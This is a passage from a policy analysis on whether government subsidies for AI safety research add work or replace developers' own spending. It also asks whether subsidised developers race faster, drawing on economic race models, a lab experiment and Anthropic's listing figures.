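Some of a research subsidy can go to higher pay for scientists rather than more research, because most research spending goes on salaries and training more scientists takes years. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found that American government spending on research raised scientists' pay significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was related to defence. He concluded that the usual estimates of research subsidies' effects may be 30 to 50 percent too high. A grant that appeared to buy £3 million of extra research would then have bought between £2 million and £2.3 million.

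Suppose 100 safety researchers earn £300,000 each, and a subsidy raises the money available for their salaries by 20 percent, from £30 million to £36 million. If a 10 percent rise in pay attracts about 5 percent more researchers, pay rises by 13 percent and the number of researchers by only 6 percent. About £3.9 million of the extra £6 million goes to raises for the original 100 researchers.

Employers without a subsidy also have to match the higher salaries. A grant to a leading developer could therefore reduce the amount of research universities can afford, even if the developer didn't cut its own budget.

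Dechezleprêtre and colleagues think this problem was less serious in their study, because inventors move to Britain from abroad and patents rose along with spending. AI developers can also recruit safety researchers from their own capability teams, which might make the supply more flexible than it was for physicists. But experienced safety researchers are scarce, so a large subsidy introduced quickly would probably raise their pay a lot. Fellowships that train new researchers would ease the shortage after a few years.

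### From small firms to leading developers

The energy grants worked best for young companies that had promising projects and could not raise money for them. This hardly describes a leading AI developer. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing in October 2026 gives unusually detailed figures, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* summarises:

| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Amount |
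|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure costs | $8.9 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.7 billion |
| Net loss | $80.7 billion |
| Cash and short-term investments at the end of June | $131.7 billion |

The net loss makes Anthropic look much poorer than it is. About $72 billion of the loss is an accounting charge, recorded because investors' rights to convert their notes into shares became more valuable as the company did. At the rate in the table, a $10 million grant equals less than three hours of Anthropic's revenue.

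Figures for other developers are less complete. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, reported revenue of $350 billion for 2024. Press reports put OpenAI's yearly revenue in the tens of billions of dollars, but OpenAI has not confirmed the most recent figures. Anthropic's value is also unconfirmed. The news report *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* gives investors' estimates of about $1.5 trillion, down from about $2 trillion a week earlier.

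If a company with $131.7 billion in hand leaves a safety project undone, the reason is something other than a lack of money. The project may be worth less to the company than it costs, in which case a grant that covers the difference can persuade the company to do it. Or the company may lack researchers, chips or time, in which case a grant will do little. Anthropic warns in the filing that using AI to speed up its research may make its models more capable faster than it can develop and test matching safety measures.

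Howell's positive results are therefore weak evidence about fixed grants to leading developers. Her finding about larger firms that win many awards is more relevant to them, and it suggests replacement. The official British estimate for large companies is more encouraging, but it concerns a credit that grows with a company's research spending, and it covers research of all kinds. Howell's positive results should apply better to start-ups that sell safety tools, which, like the energy companies, are small and short of cash.

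### Terms meant to secure extra work

A government can try to pay only for work above a baseline, an estimate of what the developer would have done anyway. The American tax credit proposal discussed earlier uses the previous year's spending as its baseline, which works badly for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier. If it had spent a constant 2 percent of revenue on safety (an invented share), its safety spending would have risen from $23 million to $326 million. A 25 percent credit on the increase would have paid it about $76 million, although safety's share of revenue had not changed.

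A better baseline would be safety's share of the developer's total research spending or computing power. In this case the developer would have earned nothing until that share rose above 2 percent. The government could calculate the baseline from the years before it announced the scheme and keep it fixed for several years, so the developer would have no reason to cut its safety work in one year to qualify for more money in the next. But a fixed baseline becomes less accurate over time, particularly if an incident persuades every developer to do more safety work.

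Baselines are hard to administer, and some governments have dropped them. France originally paid its research tax credit only on increases in spending but switched to total spending in 2008, according to Bozio, Irac and Py. Britain also pays on total spending. Any baseline for safety work would need an audit, because a developer gains by understating its past work or overstating its current work. The National Audit Office's *Tax measures to encourage economic growth* (2024) describes what can go wrong without careful checks. Error and fraud in Britain's research relief for smaller companies have probably cost the government several billion pounds.

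Co-funding, in which the developer shares a project's cost, discourages it from proposing worthless work, but the developer will most readily share the cost of projects it already wanted to do. If it planned to spend £10 million on a project and the government pays half, the developer saves £5 million and does no extra work. The energy grants required no co-funding and still had large effects. Co-funding is therefore more useful for checking quality than for showing that public money adds work, and a government that wants to do both could combine it with a baseline.

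A government can also choose projects with little commercial value. Officials may find this uncomfortable, since a commercially promising project is more likely to produce a success they can point to. Wallsten argues in *The R&D Boondoggle* that government should reward programme managers for choosing projects that benefit society rather than for funding what companies would do anyway, but he admits that such a system would be hard to run. A manager who picks risky projects will have more failures, and a superior may not be able to tell whether bad luck or bad judgement caused them.

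Past publications are a rough guide to what developers neglect. Delaney and colleagues counted many interpretability papers, mostly from Anthropic, but none on how several AI systems interact. A grant to Anthropic for interpretability would probably have replaced more of the company's own spending than a grant to study interacting systems. But the count predates the Hugging Face attack, which gave developers a reason to study groups of agents.

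Replacement may be less of a loss if public money comes with different terms. Howell and colleagues studied researchers at 22 American universities whose fields lost federal funding. Private funders partly made up for the cuts, and the affected researchers published less and became twice as likely to appear as inventors on patents. So a public grant that mostly replaces a developer's money can still be useful if it leads researchers to publish results that the developer would have kept to itself.

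### Recovering money from high profits

If a government cannot prevent replacement, it can try to recover some of its money. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises semiconductor factories in the United States, is a recent model. The Department of Commerce required companies that received more than $150 million in direct funding to share part of any returns that exceeded their own forecasts by an agreed margin. These payments could not exceed 75 percent of a company's grant.

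Suppose an AI developer receives $200 million for safety work and forecasts a profit of $1 billion. It agrees to repay a quarter of any profit above $1.2 billion, which is 20 percent more than the forecast. If it earns $1.5 billion, it repays a quarter of the extra $300 million, or $75 million. The rule also discourages misleading forecasts, because a company that predicts low profits to show that it needs a subsidy will have to repay more if it does well.

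Profit-sharing reduces what a subsidy costs the government but does not increase the amount of safety work. In the example at the start of this section, a government that recovered £7 million of its £10 million grant would have paid £3 million for £3 million of extra work. That is a fair price, but £7 million of the grant would still have replaced the developer's own spending. Repayment should depend on the company's overall profits, because tying it to the safety project's success would weaken the developer's reason to do the project well.

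The terms of a subsidy may not last. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. It paid with $5.7 billion of CHIPS Act grants that Intel had not yet received and $3.2 billion from a related defence programme. Intel announced that the deal also cancelled the profit-sharing and repayment terms on the $2.2 billion it had already received. The amended agreement no longer required Intel to meet construction milestones to get the money, though it kept some limits, such as on using the funds for dividends.

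Taxpayers may profit from the deal, since the value of shares has no cap. But similar changes to a safety subsidy would remove the conditions that tied it to safety. A government that owned a tenth of an AI developer would also profit when the developer sold more, while being responsible for judging whether its products were safe. The profit-sharing rule was easier to renegotiate because it was in the department's funding terms, not in the Act. A legislature could make the baseline and repayment terms of a safety subsidy harder to change by writing them into law.

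### Data that would settle the question

The most useful records would be each developer's safety spending, staff and computing power, project by project, for several years before and after a subsidy begins. Developers would have to use a common definition of safety work. They would also have to give an auditor their budget plans from before the government announced the scheme, since these are the closest thing to a record of what they would have done without it. Salary records would show how much of any increase in spending went into higher pay.

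The AI Security Institute could get some evidence on outside researchers by asking the teams behind the 41 shortlisted applications that the Alignment Project turned down whether they did the work anyway. If 12 had, for example, that would be 29 percent, though with so few teams the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 45 percent. Comparing rejected teams with funded ones would be most informative for applications that only just missed out, as in Howell's study.

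There are too few leading developers to compare those that receive subsidies with those that don't, but a government could compare projects within a single company. For example, a developer could rank 40 possible safety projects and state that it will pay for the top 20 itself. The government would then fund ten of the bottom 20, chosen by lottery, and a year later an auditor would check which of the 40 went ahead.

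| Top 20 that went ahead | Funded by lottery | Bottom projects that went ahead unfunded | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 | The grants added ten projects |
| 13 | 10 | 0 | The grants replaced seven projects and added three |
| 20 | 10 | 6 | The developer understated its plans, and the grants added about four |

A developer might drop some of its top projects for reasons unrelated to the grant, such as a change in technology. The government could allow for this by starting grants at different developers in different years and counting how many planned projects each developer dropped before its grants began.

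## Do subsidised developers race faster?

A developer that cuts its own safety budget after receiving a grant can spend the savings on making its models more powerful. The public could then be less safe even if total safety spending has risen.

A subsidy could raise a developer's speed by three routes:

1. It frees money for capability work.
2. It makes haste less dangerous, so the developer has less reason to wait.
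3. It pays for methods that improve capabilities as well as safety, as RLHF did.

The money a subsidy frees up matters least for the richest developers, such as Anthropic, which already have plenty of cash. Chips are scarcer than cash, so extra safety work may have to take computing power from other work, which could slow a developer down.

Extra resources could also make a developer more careful. A company that cuts corners because it cannot afford both speed and safety might do more safety work if it had more money.

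### A prize for the winner and a danger for everyone

Gan models three developers going through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers.

A developer that does more capability research finishes sooner, which makes it more likely to win a commercial prize. A one-year lead over two evenly matched rivals raises its chance of winning from 33 to 55 percent. But a catastrophe at any of the three developers ruins them all. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower developer usually knows more about controlling its models when it reaches each level of capability.

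A developer's expected payoff is

*U* = *e*^(−*H*) × *e*^(−*rT*) × (*pΠ* + *B*)

The first term is the chance that nobody causes a catastrophe, where *H* is the total danger over the period. The second reduces the payoff for finishing late, where *T* is the finishing time. The last is the developer's chance of winning the prize, *p*, times the prize, *Π*, plus the rest of the company's value, *B*.

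A developer will wait another month only if waiting reduces *H* by enough. With Gan's numbers, the necessary reduction has three parts:

- Any delay postpones the payoff, which requires a reduction of 0.25 percentage points.
- One developer's delay removes only a third as much danger as a delay by all three, but it bears the full cost of its own delay. This adds 0.5 points.
- Waiting gives rivals a better chance of the prize, which adds 7.5 points.

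The total is about 8.3 points. If all three developers had to slow down together, none would fall behind, and a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough to justify another month. A safety subsidy doesn't change the prize, so most of the pressure to hurry remains.

### What happens when everyone does more safety work

Gan then raises the share of computing power that every developer must spend on safety. The table's figures for unchanged capability research come from applying his formulas with that share held at 50 percent.

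| Safety share | Capability share when developers race | Chance of catastrophe when they race | Chance if capability research stayed at 50% | Chance under a common limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 65% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 46% | 4.1% |

When the safety share rises to 25 percent, developers increase capability research until nothing is left for customers. The safety work alone would reduce the risk by 29 percentage points, but the extra speed cancels about 8 of them, roughly a quarter of the benefit. Developers still end up much safer than before.

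A common limit does far more because it removes the speed that was there from the start. But it is an extreme policy. With a 5 percent safety share, the best limit cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of computing power and stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 69. If the limit can delay the finish by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent, which is still slightly lower than with five times the safety share and no limit.

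A subsidy might instead make each month of safety research more productive, for example by paying for better tools. The response then depends on how productive the research was to begin with:

| Productivity of safety research (baseline = 1) | Capability share when developers race | Chance of catastrophe when they race | Chance if capability research stayed at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 95% | 89% | 86% |
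| 1 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 1.25 | 61% | 66% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 59% | 51% |
| 2 | 95% | 44% | 32% |

When safety research has a productivity of 0.75, waiting achieves too little to justify falling behind, so developers race as fast as they can. As productivity rises, they at first slow down, because a month's delay now produces useful knowledge. Above the baseline, they speed up again because less danger remains for a delay to remove. The faster race cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain, so risk still falls.

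These numbers are illustrative. The 18-month period and the 75 percent risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that developers would spend half their computing power on capability research. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead, the common limit reduces it to 3.8 percent, a much smaller gain.

The model also imposes the safety share, and nobody pays for it. The developers' payoffs leave out income from customers, so developers give up customers too readily, and the model probably exaggerates how much they would speed up. For the same reason, developers free to choose would move their customers' computing power into safety without any subsidy. The model therefore cannot show how much safety work a grant would buy, and it leaves out the money a grant would free up. In the 2023 model behind certified subsidies,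 where developers can choose, an earmarked subsidy also raised both safety and capability work.

### Safety methods that also raise capability

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses a similar model with a single regulated developer. In one version, each unit of computing power spent on safety also advances capability a fifth as much as a unit spent on capability research.

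Suppose this developer raises its safety share from 5 to 14.5 percent and keeps capability research at 50 percent. By Gan's formulas, the side effect would make it finish about six days sooner. The chance of catastrophe would be 58.7 percent, or 58.1 percent if safety work had no effect on capability. Even if safety work advanced capability as much as capability research does, the developer would finish only about four weeks sooner.

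The one-fifth figure is an assumption, and a regulator fixes the shares. Developers may favour projects that also improve their products, so subsidised work could raise capability more than safety research does on average.

Publishing a subsidised safety method would keep it from giving one developer a lead. In Gan's race model, if all developers publish every capability finding at once, nobody can get ahead, so they slow to the pace of the common limit. A grant that required developers to publish a few safety methods would remove only a small part of the competition, and foreign rivals could use the methods too.

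### Taking chips from customers or from capability research

A developer that cannot quickly get more chips has to take the computing power for extra safety work from existing uses. Gan compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. In his analysis, a regulator minimises the chance of catastrophe but cannot reduce the value of the services customers receive during the takeoff period by more than 11.5 percent.

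| Source of extra safety computing | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75.0% |
| Customers | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Capability research | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

Taking a percentage point of computing power from capability research reduces the danger 25 percent more than taking it from customers, because safety knowledge has more time to build up. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up when the takeoff period ends.

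The better source depends on how many of those chips customers could use. If they could use enough to have more than 63.5 percent of all computing power, it is better to take chips from them now. Otherwise, some chips should come from capability research too. The last row of the table assumes that customers could never use more than their present 45 percent.

The timing of the extra safety work matters more here than the source of the chips. If the developer takes the chips from customers but does most of the work early, the chance of catastrophe falls to 51 percent. What it learns early protects against more of the danger ahead, and customers lose less by giving up chips while models are weaker.

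If capability research takes more than 64 percent of a developer's computing power, the developer loses less by taking computing power from that research than from customers, however much customers could use. Gan calculates from Anthropic's stock market filing that at least 73 percent of the company's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share may be below 64 percent. The result also depends on Gan's assumption about how quickly extra computing power loses value to customers.

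A safety grant could require a developer not to increase the share of its computing power that goes to capability research. In the race model, when developers spend 25 percent on safety, holding that share at 50 percent would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 46 percent instead of 53.6 percent. An auditor could check the share in the computing logs, but the condition would not bind rivals that took no grant.

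### When more resources make developers careful

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed humans at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the chance of disaster only when the number of firms is above a critical level.

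Below that level, each firm expects a net gain when AGI arrives, even after accounting for the chance of losing the race or of a disaster. More resources bring that gain sooner, so staying in the race is worth more and a firm has less need to take risks to finish first. Above that level, each firm expects a net loss when AGI arrives. More resources bring that loss sooner, and only winning would compensate for it, so firms hurry to finish first.

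A simple game of this kind shows the change. The chance of disaster equals the share of resources the winning firm put into speed. The winner gains 100 if there is no disaster, and every firm loses 100 if there is one. Firms discount the future at 10 percent a year, and a firm that put everything into speed would take ten years on average to build AGI.

| Number of firms | Value of AGI's arrival to each firm | Chance of disaster | Chance with ten times the resources |
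|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 22% | 14% |
| 2 | 14 | 24% | 21% |
| 3 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | −12 | 27% | 28% |
| 8 | −19 | 28% | 30% |

The critical number in this game is three, but that depends entirely on the invented payoffs. UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the model's three authors work, explains that firms keep racing even when they expect a loss because a disaster would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. With five firms in the game above, each expects to lose 7, after discounting, if it stays in. A firm that dropped out would expect to lose 14, because the other four would keep racing.

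Dziuda, a co-author, suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This is a reason not to subsidise struggling developers to keep them in the race, but not a reason to deny subsidies to start-ups that only sell safety tools. Gan's race model also supports limiting the number of developers, since the chance of catastrophe in the model is 53 percent with two developers and 81 percent with four.

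Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public developer can sometimes improve welfare. According to UChicago Harris, a government project that put safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful. Such a project would also add a competitor, so the benefit depends on it staying cautious when it falls behind.

Gan's results suggest that when one developer slows down, its rivals slow down only partly. If one of his three developers almost stops capability research, the others cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about a quarter of what would be achieved if all three were held to the same limit. This case concerns an existing developer that slows down, so it is only an indirect guide to what a new public developer would do.

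### People in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), and 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose between safe work, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe work, which moved them forward one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff.

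The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, but unsafe work could cause a setback that wiped out the winner's earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had worked unsafely, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With the 90 percent maximum, a winner who had worked unsafely in two thirds of the rounds faced a 60 percent chance of losing everything.

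The researchers predicted that players would be safer with a maximum of 90 percent than with 60 percent, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Further analysis of 338 participants found that they tended to copy their opponents. If the opponent had just worked unsafely, a player's odds of doing the same were about 80 to 140 percent higher, depending on the statistical model.

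The evidence that players work less safely when they fall behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had worked safely, the one behind was more likely to switch to unsafe work, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full models. In simpler models, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to work unsafely. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance.

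The copying in the experiment suggests that a subsidy might do more if rivals could see the safety work it paid for. But the experiment included no subsidy. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how they would have behaved without competition. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

### Why the models disagree, and how to find out

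The models make different assumptions about what limits safety. In Gan's model, much of safety depends on time, so a developer that already has good safety methods gains less by waiting. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, safety and speed compete for a firm's resources, so a firm with more resources can put more into both. A subsidy is more likely to bring releases forward if developers are waiting for safety work to finish, and more likely to make them careful if they skip safety work for lack of staff or chips.

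Some evidence suggests that developers sometimes wait for safety work before releasing models. According to Gan, Anthropic says in its filing that it has delayed releases so that safety measures could keep pace with capabilities. A government could ask developers to record the reason for each delay, then check whether subsidised work shortened the delays or prevented releases that would have gone ahead without it.

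The models also differ on what developers stand to gain, and nobody can directly observe whether a company expects to benefit from AGI. UChicago Harris points out that firms may support common rules because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety, which fits the behaviour of executives who call for regulation while investing heavily. But a company risks little by calling for regulation, so a binding offer to slow down if rivals did the same would be stronger evidence.

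The most useful records would show how each developer uses its chips. Suppose a developer has 50,000 chips on capability research, 5,000 on safety and 45,000 serving customers, and a grant pays for 5,000 more on safety. Different results would point to different responses:

| Capability chips | Safety chips | Customer chips | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 | The developer added chips for safety and did not race faster |
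| 55,000 | 5,000 | 45,000 | The grant replaced its own safety spending, and capability research got the savings |
| 45,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 | Chips were scarce, so capability research slowed |
| 55,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | Safer work encouraged the developer to race faster at its customers' expense |

Developers' computing power grows quickly even without subsidies, so an auditor would again need to compare it with plans made before the grant. Developers would also need better records of how much computing goes to safety. Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research computing did, but the estimate relied on best-effort labels for a single week in 2026.

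Chip counts would not show whether a safety method itself raises capability. To measure that, a developer could train two small models with the same data and computing power, using the method on only one, and compare their scores on ordinary capability tests. The gap might grow or shrink with larger models, so the developer should repeat the comparison at several sizes.

Unsubsidised rivals would have to keep the same records, because they might either speed up to catch a subsidised developer or copy its caution. Staggering the grants would also let a government check whether rivals moved chips into capability research after each grant began.
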